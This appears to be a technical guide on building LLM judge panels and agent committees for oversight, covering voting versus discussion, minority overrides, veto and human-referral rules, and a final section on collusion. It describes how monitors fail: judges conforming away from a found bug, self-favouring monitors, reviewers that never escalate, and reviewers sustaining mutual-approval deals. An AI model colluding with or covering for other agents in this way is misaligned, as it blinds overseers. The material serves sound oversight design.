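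Running a program or using a calculator should produce different errors from reading a solution. Kohli, Li and colleagues, Laddha and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch tested only panels of models reading text, so their results do not show how much adding these checks would help. Suppose a panel of models approves 10% of wrong programs, and any check added to it can veto an approval. Adding a model that repeats nine in ten of the panel's errors would reduce this to 9%, while adding a set of tests that catches half of them would reduce it to 5%. Tests also have systematic gaps, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to exploit them.

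Human members are also largely untested, since Kohli only simulated them. People may notice errors that models share, but an ordinary vote is a poor way to use a person who is usually less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. Even if errors were independent, the appropriate weight for such a person's vote would be 0.31, compared with 2.20 for a model that is right 90% of the time. It would take eight such people, all agreeing, to outvote the model. A person is probably more useful for examining selected cases using evidence the models did not have.

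### Deciding whether another member pays

1. Collect labelled questions like the ones the panel will decide, and have every candidate judge answer them separately. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled down with 200 to 300 questions. Set aside a second group of questions for the final comparison.

2. Calculate each judge's accuracy, the error correlation for each pair, and the effective number of votes. Kohli advises caution when effective votes are less than half of the panel's size, but this rule mostly penalises large panels. Three judges with a correlation of 0.45 pass with 1.6 votes, while nine judges with a correlation of 0.13 fail with 4.4.

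3. Try replacing members before adding any. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with less accurate ones whose errors overlapped less. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose from thousands of possible panels and measured the gain on the same questions, so some of it may be luck. Use the second group of questions to check any replacement.

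4. Compare the panel with its best single member on the second group of questions, choosing that member from the first group. If the panel is no more accurate, use the single judge and spend the savings on references, tests or human review.

5. Add members in pairs when there are two possible answers. A fourth judge adds nothing to three equally accurate independent judges if a coin toss settles ties. Count how many wrong decisions the new pair corrects and how many right ones it reverses. The pair pays for itself if the net gain in accuracy, multiplied by the cost of a wrong decision, exceeds the cost of the two votes. If each vote costs $0.02 and a wrong decision costs $5, the pair has to raise accuracy by at least 0.8 points.

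6. Check that the sample is large enough to detect that gain. If the new pair changes 3% of decisions, it takes about 1,800 labelled questions for a gain of 0.8 points to stand out from chance. When that many labels would cost more than the pair could save, keep the smaller panel.

7. Measure the error rate of unanimous verdicts separately if they will skip further review. Even 300 unanimous verdicts without a mistake are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. Repeat the measurements during training and whenever a member changes.

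## Deciding whether panel members vote or discuss first

Judges who vote without conferring already share many errors. If they discuss the case first, they can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also copy them. A designer has three main procedures to choose from:

- **Blind vote.** Each judge reads the case alone and gives a verdict, and the majority decides.
- **Discussion, then a vote.** Each judge gives a first verdict alone, then reads the others' verdicts and usually their reasons, and may change its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority of the final verdicts decides.
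- **Discussion until consensus.** The judges continue until they all agree. The designer has to set a limit on the number of rounds and decide what happens to panels that never agree.

The second procedure starts with a blind vote, so anyone who stores the first verdicts can compare the two on the same cases.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

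| Model | One copy | Best form of discussion | Vote before any discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting accounts for all of the gain here, but its lead over discussion is not always this large. Qwen's lead comes from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and discussion 76%. On the other six datasets, Qwen averaged 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with discussion. Llama still did 2.3 points better with voting than with discussion when arithmetic was excluded.

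Choi and colleagues also offer a model of why discussion might add nothing. Suppose an agent's belief works like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It hears five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and adds a matching ball for each. On average it adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so nine of the 15 balls are right, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays the same on average in this way a *martingale*.

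Discussion can make a panel's vote less accurate even if each member stays as accurate as before, because a panel whose members always agree is no more accurate than a single member.

The urn model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it cannot show that good arguments have no effect. The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. When the researchers used the answer key to stop Qwen agents from abandoning right answers, accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. An overseer has no answer key, and two substitutes that favoured the majority's answer reached only about 76%, slightly below the accuracy of the first vote.

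### Right majorities lost and wrong ones repaired

Accuracy can change little even when many decisions change. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model discuss multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The table shows the results for the model GLM-4.6 on 200 questions.

| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
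|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 |
| First majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell by only half a point, from 76.0% to 75.5%, but discussion changed whether the majority was right on 11 questions.

Across 6,925 discussions, 253 correct majorities became wrong, but discussion corrected many more wrong ones. In the 6,525 discussions between models that the researchers ran themselves, keeping the first vote would have preserved 251 correct majorities but prevented 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues.

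Ties probably explain part of the difference. Three copies often give three different answers to a question with many options, and the main analysis settled such ties by alphabetical order. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues treated ties as undecided. Under that rule, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting went from 1,384 to 1,465 right answers out of 2,000. It corrected 78 wrong majorities and lost 43 right ones, a net gain of 35. The other 46 additional right answers came from questions that had started without a majority. A larger blind panel might settle many of these ties too.

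The follow-up also tested having each copy revise its answer without seeing the others' answers. Revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when ties counted as wrong. When ties earned the credit expected from a random choice, it ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate.

Discussion can overturn a correct majority, and the risk depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers about equally often, but Sonnet lost 2.2% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%. One Qwen model lost 47.6%. About 59% of losses began in the first round, so one possible safeguard is to restore the first vote whenever the majority changes in that round. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions, this rule prevented 74 losses but also blocked 56 corrections of wrong majorities. All 74 prevented losses came from four models that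 often lost correct majorities. For the other models, the rule only did harm, blocking seven corrections.

### When the whole panel agrees

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) studied how discussion affects disagreement. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 programs were correct. They first voted without seeing each other's verdicts, then went through three rounds of discussion in which each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each one.

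| Round | Unanimous votes | 4–3 votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. These were easier than the rest. Of the programs that dropped out in round 1, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority was right on only 82.2% of all 600 programs. Most of the unreadable verdicts came from one judge, and agreement rose in much the same way when that judge was excluded. But with only 24 wrong majorities among the 291 programs, discussion had few errors to correct, so the experiment provides little evidence about its effect on accuracy in difficult cases.

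When the panel voted blind, it made 24 errors, 8 of them unanimous. After three rounds of discussion, 22 errors remained, all unanimous. An overseer who reviewed every split vote would have caught 16 of the errors in the blind vote but none of those that remained after discussion.

Even before discussion, a split vote in this group of programs was only a weak sign that the majority was wrong. The majority was wrong on 9.1% of split votes and 7.0% of unanimous ones. A close vote was a stronger sign. Among all 600 programs, the blind majority was wrong on 34.7% of 4–3 votes and 14.5% of all other votes.

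### Why one new vote matters only in a close case

In a panel with an odd number of members, replacing one vote with the result of an outside check can change the decision only when the majority is ahead by a single vote. Suppose an overseer does this with a panel of seven judges. If the vote is 4–3, replacing one of the four with an opposing vote makes it 3–4 and reverses the decision. If the vote is 5–2, the replacement can at worst make it 4–3, and the same side still wins.

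Shu tested this by running each program on a fifth of its tests and substituting the result for each judge's vote in turn. Before discussion, the substitution changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better. After one or more rounds of discussion, it changed none. The loss from discussion was small, since the eight changes involved only two programs and discussion also corrected two wrong majorities.

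An overseer can avoid the problem by giving the tests more than one vote. A program counted as correct in this experiment only if it passed all its tests, so a single failed test can override even a unanimous approval. But passing a fifth of the tests should not override a rejection, because the program may fail the others.

### Persuasion, conformity and second looks

Judges might agree after discussion because they heard good arguments, followed the majority, or thought about the case again. Shu separated these causes by changing what the judges saw before their second verdict. The table covers 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

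| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts and excerpts of the reasons | 93.9% |

About 80% of the increase in unanimity occurred when judges reconsidered their verdicts alone, so most of the increase does not require conformity. Seeing the other judges' real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing their reasons added 4. The judges had little chance to persuade one another, since they saw only short excerpts of each other's reasoning.

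There is still some evidence of conformity. In the real discussions, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen. One judge found a real bug but then approved the program because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

Shu also reports that 89.5% of changes in the random condition moved towards the random majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges might have moved in that direction anyway. The random verdicts were "correct" 82% of the time, so about 99% of the random majorities were for "correct", and most of the programs were in fact correct.

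### People, copies and mixed panels

Carro and colleagues compared voting with deliberation after participants had read a debate. They counted the human votes in 72 groups of three, each formed from people who had read the same debate and judged it separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, a difference of two groups.

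Most of this improvement came from the debate. After reading it, the people available for these groups were right 58.6% of the time on their own. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

After judging separately, 127 of these people discussed their verdicts in small online groups for three to ten minutes. During the discussion, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. For people, discussion was therefore about as accurate as voting, but it took longer.

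For the model panels, the researchers told about half of the judges to hold a false general belief, so accuracy started near 50%. The "consensus" row counts group decisions, and the other rows count individual verdicts.

| Panel | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, no consensus required | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, no consensus required | 50.9% | 48.1% |
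| Three varied judges, no consensus required | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied judges, no consensus required | 58.3% | 64.3% |

A majority vote by three copies was right 53.8% of the time. Requiring consensus did significantly worse, but partly because the researchers counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and these could make up as many as two thirds of the 24 panels that went from right to wrong. Sending those cases to a person would avoid some of these errors.

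Requiring consensus also put more pressure on dissenters. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time when they were free to disagree and 53.8% when they had to agree. Judges in the majority changed theirs 8.2% of the time when free to disagree and 5.1% when they had to agree.

In panels of seven copies, minority judges with a true general belief abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In varied panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This is the best evidence that variety makes discussion more useful, but the varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so the cause is unclear. The researchers also did not test voting with varied panels. Individual accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, but this could be simply because dissenters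 joined a majority that was already right, in which case a blind vote might have done as well.

### Finding flaws is different from voting

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains from deliberation. Each juror read a long solution to a competition mathematics problem, listed the faulty steps and explained what was wrong with each, rather than voting on whether the solution was right. The jurors then discussed their lists under a moderator that chose who spoke next and decided when to stop. The moderator could not see the problem or the solution, so that it would not act as an extra juror.

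The researchers compared the results with human labels for each step. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps that the jury marked and the share of sound steps that it left unmarked. The table shows the results for three copies of gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Share of faulty steps marked | Share of marked steps that were faulty | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
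| Best single copy | 55.3% | 85.0% | 69.3 |
| Steps marked by at least two copies | 52.4% | 87.2% | 67.4 |
| Steps marked by any copy | 74.1% | 80.8% | 80.2 |
| Deliberation | 78.6% | 80.8% | 82.3 |

Combining the separate lists accounted for 10.9 of the 13 points gained, and deliberation for the other 2.1. Deliberation scored higher than combining the lists in four of the six juries and lower in two. It helped most when the combined list contained many false alarms. In a jury of five strong models, it raised the share of marked steps that were actually faulty from 72.2% to 77.5%.

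Voting works badly for finding flaws because a juror who does not mention a flaw has usually missed it, not rejected it. Suppose each of three jurors has an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw. At least one will notice it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. Accepting every finding also increases false alarms. If each juror independently marks 5% of sound steps as flawed, the combined list will include about 14% of them.

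When a panel votes on a whole program, a judge who misses a bug votes "correct", and that vote counts against the judge who found it. It is better to ask the other judges whether the bug is real, which they can check by working through the input said to trigger it. Discussion then lets the panel check each specific claim, regardless of how many judges first noticed the problem.

This also makes the results of Wang and colleagues compatible with Shu's. However, their score measures only whether jurors marked the right steps, not whether the explanations were correct. Another experiment provides some evidence that the explanations help. A model tried again on 877 solutions that a jury had marked as flawed. It was right 71.2% of the time when it saw only where the flaws were, and 76.2% when it also saw the explanations and each flaw's severity.

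### When a minority should win

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) examines votes that stayed split after discussion. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and discussed them for two rounds. They still split 2–1 on 686 questions, so discussion does not always remove disagreement. Giving the models different roles, including one of resisting conformity, may have helped preserve the disagreement.

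The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or 25.5%. He and colleagues tested several ways to decide when to follow it.

| Rule | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the discussion and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The odds that the majority is right start at 511 to 175, or about 2.9 to 1. Evidence for the minority therefore justifies siding with it only if that evidence appears at least 2.9 times as often when the minority is right as when it is not. GPT-4o sided with the minority in 40% of the cases where the minority was right and 18% of the others, a ratio of about 2.2, which is too low. The classifier did so in 22% and 1.8% of those cases, respectively, a ratio of about 13, which is high enough.

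The classifier is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of the discussion. The most useful ones counted how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each of six sets of questions using the same predictions they then scored. With a single threshold, the gain was 1.1 points. Eleven of the 39 successes came from grade-school mathematics, where an agent can point to a specific mistake. The classifier also needs labelled examples, so an overseer without any should send a close split to a person or a mechanical check, not to another model with the power to overturn it.

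### An order of steps

Panel members should always cast a blind vote first, because just asking them to look again can remove most of their disagreement. Whether discussion should then change the decision depends on the models and the task, so a designer has to test it on labelled questions. The test should compare discussion with a larger blind panel that costs about the same, and treat ties as undecided.

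| Step | What to do | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the rules | Decide how to handle ties, unreadable verdicts and panels that fail to agree | The rules, instructions and model versions |
| 2. Vote blind | Have each judge give a verdict, a confidence and a list of specific flaws | Each judge's full first response, including unreadable ones |
| 3. Run outside checks | Run tests, look up references and let a proven failure veto an approval | The evidence, the result and any veto |
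| 4. Sort the cases | Send close votes and serious unresolved flaws for further review, along with a sample of unanimous votes | The vote count and the reason for sending or accepting each case |
| 5. Check the flaws | Ask the other judges whether each flaw is real, without showing them the vote count | What each judge saw, its reply and the evidence it gave |
| 6. Decide | Keep the blind verdict unless a confirmed flaw or a tested rule justifies changing it | The first and final votes, the reason for any change and any remaining dissent |
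| 7. Measure the effect | On labelled questions, count right majorities lost, wrong ones repaired and ties settled | The counts for each model and type of question |

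## Dividing a decision among specialised agents

Counting votes makes sense for a panel but not for a committee, whose members have different jobs. If one agent has read a patient's scans and four others have not, the four should not outvote the one. Instead, a member or rule has to combine the findings. A committee can therefore fail because a single specialist is wrong, and the member or rule that combines the findings strongly influences the decision.

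### Roles that exist only in a prompt

Designers can specialise an agent by giving it data, tools or training that the others lack. Telling copies of one model to act as different experts is cheaper, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that most medical systems do this. Assigning a model an expert role changes how it writes, but there is little evidence that it changes what the model decides.

*Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 cases of gastrointestinal cancer that a hospital's tumour board had already decided. GPT-5 answered each case separately as a surgical, a medical and a radiation oncologist. It used the specialty's vocabulary in at least 94% of answers, but all three roles made the same recommendation in 72 cases. The individual roles matched the board's decision 78% to 84% of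 the time. A majority vote of the three matched it 87% of the time, and a single prompt to simulate the whole board matched it 83% of the time.

The study was too small to rule out modest differences between these figures. Still, in 11 of the 13 cases where the vote disagreed with the board, none of the three roles had agreed with the board either, so a better way of combining the roles could have done little to improve agreement.

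*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared job titles with more substantial help. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores, out of 100, on four classification datasets.

| What the model received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a title nor help | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A title, such as "Data Scientist" | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
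| An expert's procedure, no title | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| A tool that summarises the data, no title | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

The procedure accounted for nearly all the improvement, and adding a title to it made little difference. The tool helped on one dataset and hurt on another, so even real specialisation has to suit the task.

### Giving a single agent the same budget

A committee usually does more computing than a single agent, and this alone can improve its answers. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore gave both the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. In one arrangement, a fact extractor, a sceptic and two solvers shared the budget, and another agent combined their work. Across four models and two sets of questions, this committee was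 right 38.1% of the time with 1,000 tokens, compared with 41.8% for the single agent. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.3% and 42.6%.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. If a chair reads only the members' summaries, an agent that reads the full documents could write the same summaries and reach the same conclusion. Dividing the work can help only when the single agent makes poor use of what it reads. They tested this by replacing part of the text with random tokens. The single agent did better than a chain of agents when 30% of the text was replaced, but worse at 70%.

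Even when roles help, separate agents may not be necessary. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that mixing several roles in one model call worked about as well as multi-agent systems, while using as many tokens as a single agent. *The More the Better?* (2026), a study of credit reviews, says a team of agents might still have an advantage when the material does not fit in one context, the subtasks share no input, or the agents have different models or tools.

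*Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) presents a committee of the last kind, which answers questions about data that change over time, such as share prices and temperatures. One analyst reads the background text, another sees charts, and a third looks up exact values. They exchange reports, and three reviewers check the claims by looking up values and running code. A final agent prefers answers based on verified claims, even if most reviewers disagree. Every system in the table has the same tools.

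| System | Tokens per question | Classification accuracy | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 32,955 | 29% | 58% |
| Single agent, reasoning step by step | 30,899 | 33% | 63% |
| General-purpose debate | 82,488 | 39% | 67% |
| Specialised committee | 77,002 | 47% | 83% |

The comparison with general-purpose debate is fair, but the single agents used less than half as many tokens as the committee. The committee also differs from the debate in both how it divides evidence and its rules for checking claims, so specialisation may not explain all of the improvement. In another test, removing the chart analyst lowered classification accuracy from 40.8% to 37.3%.

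On the financial tasks, the committee classified trends and correlations correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the best alternative. It was significantly worse at forecasting individual temperatures and filling in missing values, where comparing different views of the data helps less.

### A medical committee, one part at a time

*TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a committee for brain-tumour cases. Five specialist agents cover radiology, tissue samples, molecular tests, guidelines and treatment planning. They enter claims in a shared ledger, which links each claim to its evidence. A critic looks for contradictions, a safety governor can block a recommendation, and a chair writes the final note. The test used 360 cases, some taken from public data and others written by experts.

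| System | Match with experts' recommended actions (F1) | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that plans and criticises its own work | 0.694 | 9.1% |
| Specialists and critic, talking freely | 0.708 | 8.7% |
| Specialists and critic, using the ledger | 0.741 | 6.8% |
| The same committee with the governor | 0.772 | 3.9% |

Dividing the work among specialists added only 1.4 points, while the ledger and the governor each added about 3. All the systems had the same token limit, but the single agent may not have reached it, since its reported cost was about half the full committee's.

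The size of the governor's effect is uncertain, because what is described as the same committee without a governor got different results in a separate test from those in the third row. In the separate test, it scored 0.776 and made harmful recommendations 11.7% of the time. The governor therefore prevented harmful recommendations in 2.9% to 7.8% of cases, and may not have improved the match with experts at all. It also raised unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points.

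When the researchers made one specialist submit a confident false claim, the full committee's score fell from 0.772 to 0.697, about what the single agent scored without interference. Harmful recommendations rose to 6.1%.

### Who may propose, object, veto and call a human

A committee's designer has to decide what each member may do before the committee starts work. In the TumorBoard system, the radiology agent may not recommend treatment, and the treatment planner may not reinterpret tissue samples. If a member's evidence is missing, these limits leave a visible gap instead of letting another member guess.

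An objection should name a specific fault, such as an outdated guideline or a missing test. The TumorBoard critic names such faults, and the specialist must respond with new evidence, a narrower claim, lower confidence or a request for human review, rather than repeat the original claim.

A veto lets one member stop a decision that everyone else supports. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes two critics that check the work of other agents. A single "Reject" vote sends the work back for revision, and a single "Malicious" vote, for fabricated results, fails it. Such vetoes stop some good work too, and each extra critic adds false alarms, as when a jury accepts every flaw that any juror lists. The designer must also decide whether anyone can lift a veto, which the chair cannot do in the TumorBoard system.

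The rule for referring cases to a human can weaken over time. The medical system in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) refers a case to a clinician when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises by 0.001 each time the clinician accepts the system's decision and falls by the same amount each time the clinician changes it. It therefore tends to rise until clinicians are changing half of the decisions they see. A clinician who approves everything without reading it would soon receive very few cases. For the threshold to settle where clinicians change 10% of decisions, it should fall by 0.009 after each change.

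### Letting a reviewer overrule only with evidence

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested how much power a reviewer should have. Each task had seven options. The right choice was the best one that satisfied a binding rule, such as a budget limit. The reviewer saw a proposal that was correct, broke the rule, or obeyed the rule but was not the best. Ali then applied the reviewer's response in two ways:

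- **Broad override:** the reviewer's recommendation replaces the proposal.
- **Evidence gate:** the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the reviewer gives figures showing that the proposal breaks the rule and the replacement does not. A program checks the figures.

Because the response was the same in both cases, any difference came from the reviewer's authority. There were 96 policy tasks and 96 tasks about choosing public projects. The table shows how much more often the final choice was the best one with the gate than with broad override, in percentage points.

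| Tasks and reviewer | Correct proposal | Proposal that broke the rule | Permitted proposal that was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, each reviewer with broad authority replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate leaves alone both correct proposals and permitted ones that could be better, so it was bound to help with the first kind and hurt with the second. The experiment measures the size of those effects.

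Which procedure is better depends on how often the proposer is right. Suppose no proposals break the rule and a share *c* of them are correct. For Qwen on the project tasks, the gate does better when 59.4 × *c* is greater than 51.0 × (1 − *c*), or when *c* is above 46%. For Mistral, the threshold is 68%. On the policy tasks, it is 2% for Qwen and 7% for Mistral.

Ali also gave the reviewer an explicit choice between keeping, replacing and escalating the proposal. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated anything, so a committee should not rely on its members to identify cases that need human review.

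The models were small and chose from short lists, and a program could check the binding rule. Many real duties are harder to check, and Ali points out that a gate will enforce an incomplete rule as reliably as a complete one.

### A short menu of actions

Limiting what a committee can do also limits the damage it can cause. *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (Ratcliff, 2026) used a committee of language models to help plan measurements on a simulated neutron spectrometer, an instrument for studying magnetic materials. A numerical program normally picks each measurement. If the program favours a wrong theory early on, it may keep refining that theory instead of testing it.

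Two models each propose a next step, and a third chooses one of the proposals or a safe fallback. The models can switch the program between exploring and refining, and add a few measurements from a list that has already passed the safety checks. Because they cannot change the data analysis or override the instrument's limits, a bad decision mostly wastes measuring time.

In one test, the program needed 34 measurements to identify the right theory without the committee and 9 with it. A simple fixed rule, which measured wherever the two leading theories disagreed most, needed 6. In a second test, the figures were 23, 8 and 5. When Ratcliff repeated both tests with five random starts, the committee and the fixed rule needed the same median number of measurements. The fixed rule failed in a harder test where the decisive measurement involved a lower-ranked theory, but the committee and a broader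 fixed rule both succeeded. A designer should therefore try an ordinary program before adding a committee.

### Advising people who decide

AI members can also advise without any power to decide. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a hospital board discussed 17 patients as usual and saw recommendations from two language models only after reaching its decision, so the models could not influence the doctors' first judgment. A model substantially improved one decision by pointing out a missed follow-up examination. With so few patients, the true rate of such improvements could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

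*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a committee of four agents to examine decisions that Greek public bodies publish. The agents would cover law, budgets, procedure and fairness to citizens, and would report where they disagree. The researchers have neither built nor tested this committee. They did test a simpler system that answers questions about the decisions, but it got only 60% of spending totals right, and a budget agent would need to be much more accurate.

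### One loan, four members

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage process with four agents, and the following example is modelled on it. Suppose a bank limits monthly debt payments to 43% of income and requires insurance on loans above 80% of a property's value. Salary counts as income, but freelance earnings count only if a loan officer judges them likely to continue. An applicant with a stated income of $6,900 a month wants to borrow $256,200.

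| Member | Evidence | Finding | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agent | Credit reports | Existing debts cost $700 a month | Object |
| Income agent | Payslips and invoices | $6,000 in salary and $900 in freelance earnings | Object |
| Property agent | Valuation | The house is worth $300,000, so the loan is 85.4% of its value and insurance costs $120 a month | Object |
| Underwriter | The application and the other members' findings | The applicant can afford the loan | Propose, but not change a finding |

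1. The underwriter proposes approval. The mortgage would cost $1,900 a month, which brings total payments to $2,720, or 39.4% of the stated income.
2. The income agent objects that only the salary counts so far. Payments would be 45.3% of $6,000.
3. A program checks the payslips, the policy and the arithmetic. The objection is correct, so it blocks the approval. The underwriter cannot override it.
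4. The underwriter proposes a loan of $240,000 instead. This is exactly 80% of the property's value, so it needs no insurance. The mortgage would cost about $1,780 a month, and total payments would be 41.3% of salary. The program confirms that this loan is within the limits.
5. The underwriter also argues that the freelance earnings will continue. No program can settle this, so the committee sends the question to a loan officer, along with the invoices. If the officer agrees, the applicant can have the original loan with insurance. Otherwise, the bank offers $240,000.

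A majority vote might have approved the original loan by three to one, because three of the members had no evidence of their own about income. The gate prevented this only because the income agent objected. If that agent had misread the payslips, nobody else would have noticed. The bank should have people check a sample of approvals that drew no objection. It can also feed false findings to one agent at a time, as Liu and colleagues did, and count how many bad loans get through.

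## Preventing and detecting collusion

In the loan example, the bank avoided a bad decision because the income agent objected. If the income agent and the underwriter had settled into never challenging each other, the bank would have approved the loan and the record would have shown no disagreement. Debate has the same weakness, because in the halving procedure the judge checks only the step on which Alice and Bob disagree. If Bob accepts every false number, the judge has no step to check.

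*Collusion* means that agents whose job is to check one another coordinate towards an outcome the overseer did not ask for. They can collude without exchanging secret messages, as two reviewers do when each has learned that the other returns favours.

### Agreement that is not collusion

Agents can be lenient with one another for reasons other than collusion, and an overseer can often find the reason by changing one thing at a time.

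| What is happening | Why the agents agree | How an overseer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Each makes the same mistake separately | They still agree when they have had no contact |
| Conformity | One follows verdicts it has seen | Hiding those verdicts brings the disagreement back |
| Favouring one's own model | The work resembles what the reviewer would have produced | A reviewer from another model family is stricter |
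| Legitimate cooperation | The overseer asked them to work together | An outside check confirms the result |
| Collusion | Each expects something in return, or both want the same outcome | The same model is stricter without the shared history or the stake in the outcome |

Favouritism can do as much damage as collusion. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found that judges preferred their own model family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the other three judges. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models monitoring for mistakes judged the same action differently when the context implied that it was their own. The bias was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions, where monitoring matters most.

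Cooperation can also be useful. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find exactly where they disagreed. When less expert models judged the results, they were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. An overseer should therefore try to prevent only cooperation that replaces checking.

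### What each agent earns

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer in a debate. The judge approves it 20% of the time if Bob exposes the error and 90% of the time if he says nothing. Alice's reward is the approval rate and Bob's is the remainder, so their rewards sum to one.

In mutual review, Alice and Bob each submit faulty work and review the other's. Each earns 1 point if the other approves their work and 0.3 points for rejecting the other's work.

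| Arrangement | What they do | Alice earns | Bob earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Bob exposes the error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Debate | Bob says nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mutual review | Both reject | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mutual review | Alice rejects, Bob approves | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Mutual review | Both approve | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Bob stays silent in the debate, Alice gains 0.7 points and he loses 0.7. No deal can leave both of them better off, because their combined score never changes.

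In mutual review, both reviewers do better if both approve than if both reject. If they meet only once, each earns more by rejecting, whatever the other does. But if they expect to meet again, each can approve until the other rejects, then reject in every later round. If the probability of another round is always δ, keeping this deal is worth an expected 1/(1 − δ) points, and breaking it is worth 1.3 + 0.3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is therefore at least as good as breaking it when δ is 0.3 or more. This is an example of a general result in game theory called the folk theorem, which says that players who care enough about the future can sustain deals that would fail in a single round.

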